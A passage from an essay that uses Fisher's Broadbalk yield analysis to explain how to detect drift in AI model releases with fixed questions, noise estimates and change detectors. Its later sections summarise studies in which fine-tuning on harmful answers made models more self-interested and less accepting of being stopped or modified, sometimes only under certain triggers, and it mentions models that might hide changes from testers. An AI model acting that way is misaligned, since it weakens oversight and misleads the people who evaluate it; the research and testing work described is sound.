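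All these probabilities depend on good and bad seasons arriving in random order. Fisher tested this with October rain, since an earlier study had found that autumn rain had the most influence. He fitted the same kind of curve to the rainfall record, and the slow terms explained no more of the variation than would be expected by chance (probability 0.88). One month's rain is weak evidence about the whole climate, and he said a full investigation would have to wait for the rest of the weather data. The yields were also evidence against a slow change in the weather. Such a change should have shown most clearly in the plots most sensitive to weather, but those plots had the weakest slow changes.

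He also checked that five terms were enough. Harvests one to six years apart on plot 2b had an average correlation of 0.24, because years in the same good or bad spell resemble each other. After he removed the curve, the average was −0.08. A series with no slow change would give −0.07 in the same calculation, so the curve had captured nearly all of the slow change.

The curve does not show what caused a change. Fisher suspected that real deterioration was faster in the early years, which would have put some of it in the curve's nonlinear terms. He wrote that he could not recover the true curves of soil exhaustion from these data because they were mixed with other slow changes. His method separates changes only by how long they last, so an AI tester who used it could show that scores had shifted slowly but would need other evidence to tell whether the models or the test had changed.

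### Whether the slow changes were local

Fisher found the other evidence in neighbouring crops. A change in the climate should affect wheat across the county, while a problem specific to Broadbalk should affect only that field. So he split plot 2b's yields into the smooth curve and the yearly deviations from it, and compared each part with harvests elsewhere.

The yearly deviations had a correlation of 0.55 with Hertfordshire's average wheat yield, and the smooth curve had a correlation of −0.16, which is not distinguishable from zero. With the two parts combined, the correlation was 0.31, so the slow changes had obscured much of the connection with the county's harvests. Wheat yields at Woburn, about 20 miles away on sandy soil, had a weaker correlation with the deviations (0.34) and almost none with the curve (0.02).

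Barley on the neighbouring Hoosfield helped test whether the slow changes in wheat yield came from the farmyard manure becoming richer or poorer over the decades. The curve for Broadbalk plot 2b had a correlation of just 0.09 with the yields of the manured barley, and Broadbalk plots that received only artificial fertiliser showed similar slow changes. Hay from Park Grass showed no significant relation to either part. Fisher concluded that the cause lay within Broadbalk field.

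Rain was a partial exception, because total rainfall over the year correlated with the curve (−0.29) as well as with the deviations (−0.56). Rainfall could therefore account for nearly 9% of the curve's variance. Fisher suggested that dry years made weeding easier and so left the field cleaner for several years afterwards.

Later work gave climate a larger role. Chmielewski and Potts (1995), in *The relationship between crop yields from an experiment in southern England*, kept the slow changes in the data and analysed yields from 1854 to 1967. They found that long-term changes in yield were partly related to climate, and that rainfall and temperature together explained 33% of the variation in grain. According to Payne, they built their equations on the even years and tested them on the odd ones. That is a fair test for annual effects but a weak one for slow changes, because the slow-changing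 conditions in 1877 were much the same as in 1876 and 1878. A century also contains only a few slow swings, so a wet spell and a weedy spell could coincide by chance. The two explanations may also overlap, since rain was one of the things that kept people from weeding.

### The case that weeds were responsible

Fisher settled on weeds as the cause of the slow changes in yield largely by elimination. He could think of no other living influence on wheat that changed slowly enough, since bacteria and fungi adjust to the weather within a season. Some weeds regrow every year from deep roots, and others leave seeds that lie dormant for years. Broadbalk was also hard to clear of weeds, because there were on average only 68.5 days between carting the harvest and sowing the next crop.

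The records of weeding and weeds fit the yield curve fairly well. A surviving labour book for 1853 lists 211.5 man-days and 714 boy-days of weeding on about 14 acres, when yields were rising towards their peak of about 1860. The first botanical notes on weeds date from 1867, when yields were starting to fall, and from then until 1889 the field was often recorded as "exceedingly foul". Parliament made school attendance compulsory in 1876 and 1880, so boys were no longer available to weed. Lawes ordered hand-weeding again in 1886, but it failed in two wet summers, and in 1890 and 1891 staff sowed half the field in widely spaced rows so that they could weed between them. Parties of schoolgirls pulled weeds in the 1890s, and Lawes gave prizes to those who collected most. There is no mention of weeds in the records between 1889 and 1904, a period that includes the second peak. By 1904, after Lawes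 had died, slender foxtail grass was so thick that staff had to leave the field unsown, half at a time.

Fisher based a second argument on the size of the changes on different plots. As a percentage of average yield, the slow changes were similar on most plots, between 9% and 13%, whereas the annual swings ranged from 17% to 33%. Weeds could produce this pattern if they took over roughly the same share of every plot, perhaps a quarter in bad periods and a twentieth in good ones. But the similarity is partly an artefact, because Fisher's percentages include the variance that the four slow terms would have by chance. Subtracting it leaves about 10 to 11% on plots in the northern half of the field and 4 to 7% in the southern half. This weakens the claim that all plots suffered equally but strengthens his observation that the northern half suffered more, which is hard to explain by weather.

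Fisher's most specific evidence came from plots 17 and 18, which swapped treatments every year, one receiving minerals and the other ammonium salts. Wheat on the mineral plot was short of nitrogen, but weeds with permanent roots could live on the nitrogen they had taken up the year before. Yields from whichever of the two plots had minerals that year fell more than those from a plot given minerals every year in the bad periods of the early 1850s and the 1870s, and less in the bad period around 1915. The weed notes from the 1870s list mainly perennials such as bindweed and creeping thistle, but by Fisher's time the worst weed was foxtail grass, an annual.

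The evidence for weeds is all indirect, because nobody had counted them and the detailed labour record covers only a few years in the 1850s. Staff may also have written about weeds more often when the crop looked poor, in which case the notes would partly reflect the yields. Fisher arrived at the explanation after seeing the curve and had no experiment to test it. Yields recovered once regular fallows began in 1926, which supports him, although fallowing also helps the next crop in ways other than killing weeds.

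AI testers are likely to have similar difficulty explaining a smooth change in scores. It could come from something nobody thought to record, just as nobody at Rothamsted regularly recorded hours of weeding.

### What carries over to model releases

Fisher insisted that comparing plots in the same field and the same seasons was far more accurate than comparing average yields from different fields or seasons, even over long periods. Weather affects neighbouring plots together, and the slow changes on Broadbalk altered yields by nearly the same proportion on every plot. If weeds reduce every yield by a fifth, the ratio between two plots' yields stays the same.

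By comparing the nitrogen plots over matching years, Fisher found that the yield added by each dose changed over time. Plots 5 to 8 received the same minerals and zero, one, two or three doses of ammonium salts. Economists used them as the standard example of diminishing returns, and over the first nine years of the fitted curves the three successive doses added 9.3, 8.2 and 1.4 bushels. Over the last nine they added 5.2, 7.6 and 6.6. The plots with less nitrogen had deteriorated faster, so the third dose now added more than the first. Even a 67-year average can mislead about current yields. Plot 8 averaged 1.1 bushels more than the manured plot, but the manured plot was gaining on it and had overtaken it by the twentieth century.

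For AI, this means rerunning the old release in the same week as the new one, with the same settings, hardware and judge model, instead of comparing the new score with a stored one. An unchanged control model serves the same purpose when the old release is no longer available.

The fitted curve is least reliable at its ends. In the middle of the series, harvests on both sides constrain the curve, but at each end there are harvests on only one side, so the first and last harvests influence it more. Fisher calculated that the random error at the ends was twice the average for the whole curve. On plot 2b it is about 4 bushels in 1852 and 1918, compared with 1.4 in the middle year, 1885. The slope at the end is even less reliable, and he warned against using it for prediction. He still thought there could be little doubt that the latest low point had passed. Five years after he published, weeds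 forced Rothamsted to start the regular fallows.

The newest model release is always at the end of the curve, and it is usually the one people most want to know about. If the trend turns at the latest release, a tester should wait for later releases before believing it. A developer also has too few releases to reliably fit a curve with four bends.

Changes of wheat variety can look like slow change or annual noise, depending on how often they happen. Staff sowed Red Rostock from 1853 to 1881 and Red Club from 1882 to 1899, so any difference between those varieties would become part of the slow changes. From 1900 to 1912 they mostly sowed Squarehead's Master, but they used Giant Red in 1905, Browick Red in 1910 and Little Joss in 1911 and 1912, so differences between these varieties would look partly like annual noise. Fisher could rule out variety as the main cause of the slow changes because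 yields rose to the peak of 1860 and fell to the trough of 1876 while staff were sowing only Red Rostock.

A judge model replaced once in ten years would likewise bend the curve of scores as if the releases were slowly changing, while one replaced at every test would add to the noise. The same applies to replacing the model behind an alias. A smooth curve also can't show an abrupt change, so it spreads one over several years on either side. Before calling a bend slow drift, a tester should check the individual scores around it and the dates of all known replacements.

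### The missing replication

Broadbalk had only one strip for each treatment, a weakness that fitting a curve to the yields cannot fix. In *Analysis of variance in soil research* (2018), Webster and Lark point out that Fisher could not separate the effects of the treatments there from natural differences in the soil. Park Grass had no replication, so Fisher could not tell how much the response to any one treatment varied.

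Fisher made these faults the basis of a theory of experiments. In *The Contributions of Rothamsted to the Development of the Science of Statistics* (1934), he argued that only repeating a treatment on several plots can provide an estimate of error, and that the estimate is valid only if chance decides which plot gets which treatment. Systematic layouts can mislead consistently in one direction. The Swedish plant breeder Olof Tedin had shown this with uniformity trials, agriculture's version of a null test, in which every plot receives the same treatment and any apparent treatment difference is therefore false.

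Payne sees no cause for concern about the lack of replication when the question is how yields on one plot responded to the climate, because Broadbalk's conditions changed little from year to year and staff recorded the changes. He adds that economists often use unrepeated time series. Poulton also defends the old trials, but he recommends that any new one be replicated and randomised. Payne's argument works well for change within a strip, where the same soil provides the comparison. It is weaker for explaining why two strips changed differently, since Broadbalk's chalk, for instance, ran out sooner in some parts of the field than in others.

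An AI tester can easily ask a model the same questions again, whereas Lawes could not regrow the harvest of 1879. But the tester is no better placed than Lawes to explain a change, because each release usually comes from a single training run. If a release behaves differently from the last one, the tester can repeat the questions to confirm that the difference is real. Those repeats would not show whether the developer's new method caused it or whether another run of the same method would have produced a different result.

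Years are also imperfect substitutes for replicate plots. *The errors of long-term experiments* reports that, across 12 experiments, yields from the same plots four, six or eight years apart had an average correlation of 0.2. In one set of trials this reduced precision only slightly, but some of the estimates of error were badly wrong. Payne (2015), in *The Design and Analysis of Long-Term Rotation Experiments*, recommends methods that estimate the correlation between years as part of the analysis. Model releases from one developer probably need the same treatment, since they often share data and methods.

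### How the study of weather went wrong

Fisher wanted to remove the slow changes mainly to study the effects of weather. In a follow-up on rainfall, he used the deviations from the curves to estimate how an extra inch of rain at each time of year affected the yield. Yates (1969) reports in *Investigations into the Effects of Weather on Yields* that the results for different plots fell into three groups: those without nitrogen, those with nitrogen fertiliser, and the manured plot. Fisher was confident that the groups were real and explained them mainly by rain washing nitrogen out of the soil.

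Other researchers repeated the work on barley at Hoosfield and on wheat and barley at Woburn. The effects of rain differed from field to field, but within each field, plots with similar nitrogen again showed similar effects. William Cochran examined this discrepancy in 1935 and concluded that much of the similarity came from other sources of variation, which affected plots with similar nitrogen in similar ways but were related only by chance to the rainfall effects that Fisher's method measured. Thirteen plots in one field share every season, so agreement among them does not amount to thirteen independent confirmations. The same applies when ten sets of questions put to the same few model releases all show a decline.

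In 1961 S. F. Buck repeated the analysis on a computer and found that the total rain in the year explained almost the whole effect, with little sign that its timing mattered. Yates called the results of all these calculations "somewhat meagre". He was confident only that yields were higher in dry years, that sunshine made little difference and that temperature made none. He thought disease and late or difficult cultivation almost certainly caused much of the remaining variation. Rothamsted had avoided changing varieties for many years, partly to help relate yield to rainfall. In describing the switch to modern wheat in 1968, Poulton mentions that the attempt to relate the two had failed.

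In *The influence of rainfall on the yield of wheat at Rothamsted*, Fisher (1925) warned that short records easily produce false explanations. His example was a study of sugar in Mauritius that claimed to predict the crop from the weather with an error of about 1%, using apparently only 13 harvests. He calculated that with 13 harvests and four weather measurements that have no real effect, the chance of a multiple correlation above 0.9 is 1 in 180. With six measurements it is 1 in 20, and with eight about 1 in 4. A false correlation is even more likely if the researcher first looks through many measurements and keeps those that seem to follow the crop.

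Fisher required researchers to choose their weather variables without looking at the yields, to correct for the improvement in fit that extra variables bring by chance, and to look for complicated relationships only in long series. Extra variables would also improve the fit by chance if researchers used eight possible causes, such as training data, model size or system prompt length, to explain changes in scores across 13 model releases.

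## Experiments that create drift of known size and test whether fixed questions detect it

Fisher could not check whether his curves measured slow changes correctly, because nobody knew how much weeds had reduced each harvest. AI researchers can make that check by altering a model by a chosen amount and putting the same questions to the original and altered versions. If the questions don't detect the change, they would probably also fail to detect a similar one made by a developer.

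The experiment closest to Broadbalk's design is in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, by Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University.

### Harmful training in measured doses

Kaplan fine-tuned two small open-weight models, that is, trained the finished models further on a small set of examples. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no reasoning phase. Each training set had 6,000 medical questions with answers. Kaplan varied the share of answers that gave subtly harmful advice, from none to all, and kept everything else about the training the same. Broadbalk's nitrogen plots have a similar design.

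He then asked the models about matters other than medicine, because earlier studies had found that training on one narrow kind of bad answer can make a model behave badly in general, a side effect called emergent misalignment. One set of 30 questions tested self-interest, meaning whether a model turns down resources or powers its task does not require. Another 30 tested whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question in these two sets came in six wordings, for 180 prompts per set. The last set was 35 clearly harmful requests from HarmBench, an established safety benchmark, in one wording each. A judge model labelled every reply as aligned (acceptable) or not, and a model's score is the percentage of aligned replies.

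Kaplan measured drift from the version trained only on correct advice, because fine-tuning itself has effects. After training on correct advice, Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests was 19 points lower than the original model's, and Qwen's, with reasoning switched off, was 31 points lower. If Kaplan had used the original models as the baseline, these drops would have been attributed to the harmful answers.

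The size of the drift is known only in the sense that Kaplan knew the dose, as a farmer knows how many kilograms of nitrogen he applied. He still had to measure the effect on behaviour, which is hard to predict. A month earlier, in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) had used previous measurements to predict that two shortcuts for running a model faster would lower its output quality by 0.59 and 1.05 points on a seven-point scale. The actual losses were about twice as large, because the new test used a different method of choosing tokens and included harder problems.

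### What determines the smallest detectable drift

Each model version answered every prompt twice, which gave a null test for each of 40 combinations of model and setting. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points, but positive and negative differences largely cancelled out, so the average difference was 0.6 points. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, which is what chance should produce. The null test works even if the judge model is biased, because a judge that is too strict is equally strict with both samples and the expected difference is still zero.

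Most of the noise came from the models under test. When the judge model scored 600 replies a second time, it gave the same label to 98.5% of them, and its inconsistency accounted for only 2 to 16% of the variability in the main comparisons. Adding questions would therefore improve precision much more than using a better judge.

Kaplan reduced the noise by comparing the two versions' answers to the same prompt, so that differences in difficulty between prompts largely cancel. Fisher had compared plots within a season for the same reason. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for how much this pairing reduces the variance. If two models' scores on individual questions have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference between their average scores.

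Replies to six wordings of one question are not independent evidence. Kaplan's software therefore recalculated the drift 10,000 times, each time drawing 30 questions at random from the 30, with repeats allowed, and keeping all the wordings of each. The spread of the results gave the confidence interval. Treating every reply as independent would have understated the variance by a factor of up to three. Miller found that the same mistake understated the variance ninefold, and the standard error threefold, on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Cochran had raised a similar objection to counting Broadbalk's thirteen plots as separate confirmations.

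The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a measured difference. A difference is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true drift were exactly that large, about half of all measurements would fall below the threshold because of noise. For 80% to reach it, the true drift must be 0.84 standard errors larger. The minimum detectable drift is therefore about 2.8 standard errors. Both numbers come from the normal distribution, and *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) uses them too. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the minimum detectable drift requires four times as many questions.

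| Model and setting | Self-interest | Accepting oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

These are the minimum detectable drifts, in percentage points, for one comparison of each kind. Across Kaplan's other examples, the minimum for self-interest was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and between 6.5 and 11 for the less consistent models. For the 35 harmful requests, it was between 11 and 23 points.

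The limits differ because a model that nearly always gives the same answer produces little noise. Qwen gave the aligned answer to about 95% of the self-interest prompts with reasoning on and 85% with it off, while Llama gave it to 63%. Detecting a 5-point drift in the two noisier cases would take 50 to 140 questions instead of 30. But a score near 100% has almost no room to rise, so the test could barely detect an improvement.

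Repeating the same questions is easier than writing new ones but does less to help detect small differences between models. In one of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions has a minimum detectable difference of 13.2 points if each model answers every question once, and 7.5 if each answers ten times. By the same formula, no number of repeats would bring it below about 6.6. The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, since the other model might have scored higher on a different 198.

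Whether that uncertainty matters depends on the claim. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), someone who cares only about a specific set of questions needs to measure only the noise in the model's answers. A tester with a frozen evaluation set can therefore show quite easily, by repeating the questions, that a model now answers those 198 questions differently, but needs more questions to show that the model has become more self-interested in general. The earlier example of 500 questions asked ten times each concerned a claim about those specific questions.

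Null tests within one session also can't detect variation between sessions. Kaplan's readings of the unmodified Qwen varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, as much as the smallest drift the self-interest questions could detect. This variation is the experiment's closest counterpart to weather, since whatever affects one model on a server may affect the others there too. The cause is uncertain. In one comparison the score was 2.8 points lower on a later server, but the gap shrank to 0.3 when Kaplan excluded replies that took no position on the question. Kaplan avoided the problem for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off by comparing versions on the same server, but in his main series with reasoning on, he compared versions from different servers.

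### Drift that appeared only with reasoning switched off

The table shows the change in self-interest score, in percentage points, compared with the version trained on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
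| Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

When 75% of its training data was harmful, Qwen drifted by 30.4 points with reasoning off. With reasoning on, the same parameters showed a drift of 1.2 points, well within the noise. On 240 medical questions that Kaplan had kept out of the training data, this version gave harmful answers to 42% with reasoning off and 2% with it on. Anyone who had tested Qwen only with reasoning on would have concluded that it resisted harmful training until nearly all of the data was harmful.

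A little reasoning produced most of the reduction in drift. In a separate run, the drift at the 75% share was 21 points without reasoning and 5 points when the model could reason for up to 256 tokens, often too few for it to finish. Kaplan found little sign that the model was planning misaligned answers and then giving acceptable ones, with misaligned reasoning preceding an aligned answer in fewer than 2% of replies.

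Kaplan offers several explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also give the model's original safety training more influence over the answer. When he replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of dots, the drift fell from 23 points to 15. This suggests that the content of the reasoning is only part of the explanation, although a difference that size could still be noise. Reasoning also raises every version's score, which leaves less room for differences, but this effect is too small to account for 30 points.

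The rule for unfinished answers also affected the result. Fine-tuned versions of Qwen often used up their 8,000 tokens before answering. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded those attempts and asked again, up to three times. When he cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, a drift of about 4 points appeared at the 75% share. The longest reasoning seems to have contained more of the drift, so discarding it made the model look more stable than it was.

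A frozen evaluation set therefore includes the reasoning setting, the token limit and the retry rule as well as the questions. Rothamsted fixed the weight of manure but not the hours of hoeing, and a tester who fixes only the wording of the questions makes the same mistake. If a provider shortened the default reasoning, scores could fall sharply even if the model's parameters had not changed. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off and reporting how much reasoning the model was allowed.

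Larger models can show a similar effect with a different condition. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of harmless conversations and code with deliberate security flaws. They asked the models eight standard questions, 100 times each. Even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. When the researchers added a system prompt telling the models to format their answers as Python code, the rates rose to 25.0% and 43.3%.

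The wording of the question can matter in the same way. The team trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but gave none to someone bored on a road trip. A fixed set with only the road-trip question would have shown no change. Nobody can include every possible trigger, so flat scores are evidence of stability only under the conditions tested.

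### How an average can miss a change

Before the main study, Kaplan tried a broader set of 47 questions covering seven kinds of behaviour. For the version trained entirely on harmful advice, the overall score showed no detectable drift. It fell by 2.6 points, with a confidence interval from −8.2 to +2.4. But the self-interest score fell by about 18 points and the score for accepting oversight by about 16, although the second result was borderline.

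Averaging dilutes such a change. If two of seven equally weighted scores fall by 17 points and the rest stay the same, the average falls by about 5. The width of Kaplan's interval implies that his overall score could reliably detect only a drift of at least 7 or 8 points.

He found something similar for different subjects in his earlier work on compressed models. Storing a model's parameters with 3 bits each instead of 16 lowered its quality rating by 0.1 points on simple arithmetic and by 1.1 on multi-step mathematics. An average of the two would overstate the loss on simple arithmetic and understate it on multi-step mathematics.

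Reporting each kind of behaviour separately avoids the dilution, but with seven scores there is a greater chance that at least one will seem to have changed through luck, and the largest apparent change is likely to be exaggerated. Fisher had warned that this happens when researchers pick the weather measurements that best match the crop. Kaplan dealt with it by writing new questions for the two behaviours that had stood out, and on these, self-interest fell by 12 points instead of 18.

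### Thousands of questions and smaller changes

With many more questions, a test can detect changes of less than one point. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used about 25,000 questions from six public benchmarks to compare open-weight models with compressed versions of themselves. Most of these versions stored or processed numbers with fewer bits.

The first tests made changes that should have no effect, such as running the same command again or using a different chip. The results still changed on 1.3 to 2.8% of questions because of rounding, but the total score never moved by more than 0.14 points.

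To separate real losses from this noise, they used a method that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores questions that both versions get right or both get wrong, because those don't show which version is better. If neither version is better, the remaining questions should split about evenly between them, like tosses of a fair coin. One compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B gave a different result on 9.0% of the questions, or roughly 2,280. About 1,240 of those went from right to wrong and 1,040 from wrong to right. The net loss was only 0.8 percentage points, but a split this uneven would occur by chance about twice in 100,000 trials.

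Another compressed version changed almost as many results, 8.7%, but the changes split evenly between improvements and losses, so it had not become worse overall, as the first version had. Neither percentage is churn in the strict sense, because some of the results would have changed in any rerun.

The more often two versions disagree at random, the larger a real loss must be for a test to detect it. Kübler and colleagues say their method can detect losses of 0.3 points because it detected a 0.29-point loss in a 70-billion-parameter model. But one detection doesn't show that the method would detect a loss of that size 80% of the time. With about 20,000 questions and 4.2% of results changing, as in that comparison, the test's minimum detectable drift would be nearer 0.36 points.

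They also suggest leaving out questions that rarely change. On one benchmark, 5,604 of the 12,032 questions gave the same result in all ten runs of a noise test. The remaining questions, little more than half the total, still captured between 86 and 89% of the changes caused by two kinds of compression. Leaving questions out makes sense for a quick check of a compressed model but is risky for a series meant to last for years, because a later release could fail questions that today's model always gets right.

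### Cheap tests for any change at all

Some researchers test only whether a model has changed, which requires much less data. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) introduces TinyChange, a benchmark for comparing methods of detecting such changes. It produces 58 variants of an open-weight model, with changes that range from tiny to drastic. Some variants are fine-tuned for between 1 and 512 steps. Others have part of their parameters set to zero or random noise added to every parameter. The team applied TinyChange to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, which gave 290 variants.

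Their own detector uses token probabilities. It sends the model the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. Some services will also return the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens, which are the natural logarithms of their probabilities. A token with a 50% chance has a log probability of −0.69. These values fluctuate slightly from request to request, so the detector repeats the request, ten times in the laboratory tests, and averages the values for each token. It does the same at a later date and calculates

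S = (1/*n*) × Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

where *n* is the number of different tokens seen, *a*ᵢ is the average log probability of token *i* on the first date, and *b*ᵢ is its average on the second. If a response does not list a token that appeared in others, the detector gives that token the lowest value in the response. Suppose there are two tokens, both with an average of −0.69 on the first date, and their averages on the second are −0.60 and −0.80. The differences are 0.09 and 0.11, so S is 0.10.

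To test whether 0.10 is more than noise, the software repeatedly divides the twenty responses at random into two groups of ten and recalculates S each time. If the model has not changed, the division by date is no different from a random one. The p-value is the share of random divisions that give an S at least as large as the division by date does.

The researchers compared this detector with two others. One uses 100 multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra and compares the share of correct answers to each question. The other collects 50-token replies to 25 prompts and compares the texts. The table gives each method's AUC, which is the probability that a test of an altered model produces a larger value than a test of an unaltered one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

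| Detector | AUC | Cost of hourly testing for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Sampled text | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1. The difference in cost is beyond doubt, but the confidence intervals for the two best AUC figures overlap widely (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944). Token probabilities have a clearer advantage for very small changes. Token probabilities reliably revealed the removal of one parameter in 1,024, whereas the algebra questions required the removal of one in 16 and the sampled text required the removal of half. All three detectors had difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small number of added parameters. In one model, a single step of LoRA moved the parameters about 3,000 times less than a step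 of ordinary fine-tuning.

The main drawback is that most services do not return log probabilities. A follow-up paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), describes a substitute that needs only the text of the reply. The method searches for very short prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost equally probable. At temperature 0, rounding differences make the model alternate between them. A tiny change to the parameters is enough to break the tie, after which the model gives only one of them.

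The method samples five of these prompts three times each. An unchanged model that picks evenly between two tokens has a one-in-four chance of giving the same token all three times on one prompt, but only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so on all five. On an enlarged TinyChange with nine models, this detector reached an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year. Comparing sampled text reached at most 0.88 and cost $67, and the algebra questions did worse than in the first study. The researchers have since used both of their methods on live services.

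### Detecting a change and describing it

None of these detectors measures drift in behaviour. S is an average of absolute differences, so it has no direction, and the probabilities of the first token after "x" don't measure whether a model has become less honest or worse at medicine. A new chip or a new system prompt could also change those probabilities. The algebra detector averages the absolute change on each question, so it can detect a change when the total score is the same, but it doesn't measure whether a model has become better or worse at algebra.

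A detector can also react strongly to a harmless change. Kaplan used published code to measure how far each version's internal activity had moved in a direction associated with seeking power. Training on correct medical advice moved Qwen's reading about twice as far as the later addition of harmful answers did, yet it did not make the model's answers more self-interested. But the readings rose steadily with the share of harmful answers, including at shares where the model's answers with reasoning on showed no effect.

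The two kinds of test complement each other, as soil analysis and harvests do at Broadbalk. Chauvin and colleagues suggest running their cheap detector often and starting a fuller investigation when it finds a change. A tester could then use the frozen questions to find out what changed. If the benchmark score moves but the detector finds no change in the service, the tester has reason to check the judge model and the scoring.

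### Single alterations and slow drift

All of these experiments changed a model once and compared it with the original. Kaplan trained his versions with 25%, 50% and 75% harmful answers separately from the same starting point, so they are not successive stages of one model. His results show how large a difference the questions can detect, but they do not show that real releases change gradually. Most doses also had only one training run, so it is uncertain exactly where between 75% and 90% the drift appeared with reasoning on.

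Unlike someone tracking commercial releases, Kaplan knew what he had put into the training data and had learned from a trial run which behaviours to examine. A developer may change dozens of behaviours at once, some for the better, and outsiders do not know which ones to examine. Kaplan's models had only 8 and 9 billion parameters, and he says it is an open question whether reasoning masks drift as completely in larger ones. He also did not test models that recognise a test and deliberately hide a change.

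Fitting a trend to a series of releases can detect a smaller drift than comparing two of them, because the trend uses all the measurements. Suppose a tester measured ten releases as precisely as Kaplan measured Qwen's self-interest with reasoning on, and the score fell by the same amount each time. Comparing only the first and last releases would reliably detect a fall of about 0.36 points per release, while fitting a straight line to all ten would reliably detect a fall of about 0.25. But if differences between servers added variation with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the smallest fall the line could reliably detect would rise to about half a point per release. Testing all ten releases on one server in the same week would avoid most of this added variation, but the tester would need working copies of the old releases.

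## Preserved model releases rerun on the same questions

Anyone who has kept a copy of an open-weight release can rerun it on the same questions today. A tester can run the old release and its successor in the same week with the same machine, software and scorer, so none of these can explain a difference between the two. Rothamsted came closest to this when it sowed the old wheat Squarehead's Master beside the modern Brimstone, but it could not recreate the 1879 season to see how Brimstone would have done then.

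The comparison is still not perfectly neutral. Chat models are built to take the user's text in a particular format, which can change from one release to the next. Giving every model the oldest format puts the newer ones at a disadvantage, but giving each model its own format changes part of the instructions along with the model.

### Two upgrades, question by question

A small rise in a total score can hide large changes on individual questions. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared Meta's Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, all open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Qwen 3 ran with its reasoning switched off. Each model answered 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with 500 each from physics, law, psychology and economics. It answered every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7. All 80,000 answers came from one graphics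 card, with the models' parameters compressed in the same way.

Llama's score rose from 37.0% to 38.6%, and Qwen's from 44.9% to 47.7%. By Cacioli's noise estimates, chance would typically shift the difference between two scores by 0.2 points or less, so both gains are real for these 2,000 questions.

To find out which questions had changed, Cacioli borrowed the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology. Jacobson and Truax published it in 1991 as a way to decide whether a patient's score had changed by more than measurement error. Cacioli applied it to questions instead of patients:

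RCI = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / *S*

Here *p*₁ is the share of the old release's ten answers that were correct, *p*₂ is the same share for the new release, and *S* is the standard deviation the difference would have if nothing had changed. An index above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration.

Cacioli estimated *S* from the answers. The software randomly split each question's ten answers into two halves of five and measured how well the halves agreed across all the questions, which gives a reliability, *r*, between 0 and 1. A release's measurement error is the standard deviation of its question scores multiplied by √(1 − *r*). *S* combines the two releases' errors by adding their squares and taking the square root, because variances add, as in Fisher's analysis. For the Llama pair the errors were 0.058 and 0.062, so *S* is 0.085. A question that went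 from three correct answers to five has an index of 0.2/0.085, or about 2.4, and counts as improved. A gain of one correct answer gives an index of 1.2, which is too small to count.

Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, 11.0% of the questions reliably improved and 10.3% reliably deteriorated, a churn of 21%. For Qwen the figures were 15.3% and 12.7%, a churn of 28%. These opposing changes mostly cancelled out, and each total rose by what remained.

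The exact churn is uncertain because Cacioli's counts for the Llama pair are inconsistent. The 21% comes from 426 changed questions, but other results in the paper add up to 591, or 30%. The index also uses one value of *S* for every question, although most questions have almost no noise because the model always gets them right or always gets them wrong. On a question that a model has an even chance of getting right, two sets of ten answers from the unchanged model will differ by two or more correct answers about half the time, and the index would count each of those differences as reliable. Cacioli reports that separate noise estimates for different levels of difficulty flagged even more changes in total, but a second set of ten answers from each unchanged model would have measured the noise more directly.

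However, noise cannot account for the larger changes. Half of the 426 Llama questions, or about 11% of the whole benchmark, changed by at least five answers in ten. Even on the noisiest possible question, an unchanged model would produce a difference that large only 4% of the time. The Qwen changes are larger, with a median of nine answers in ten.

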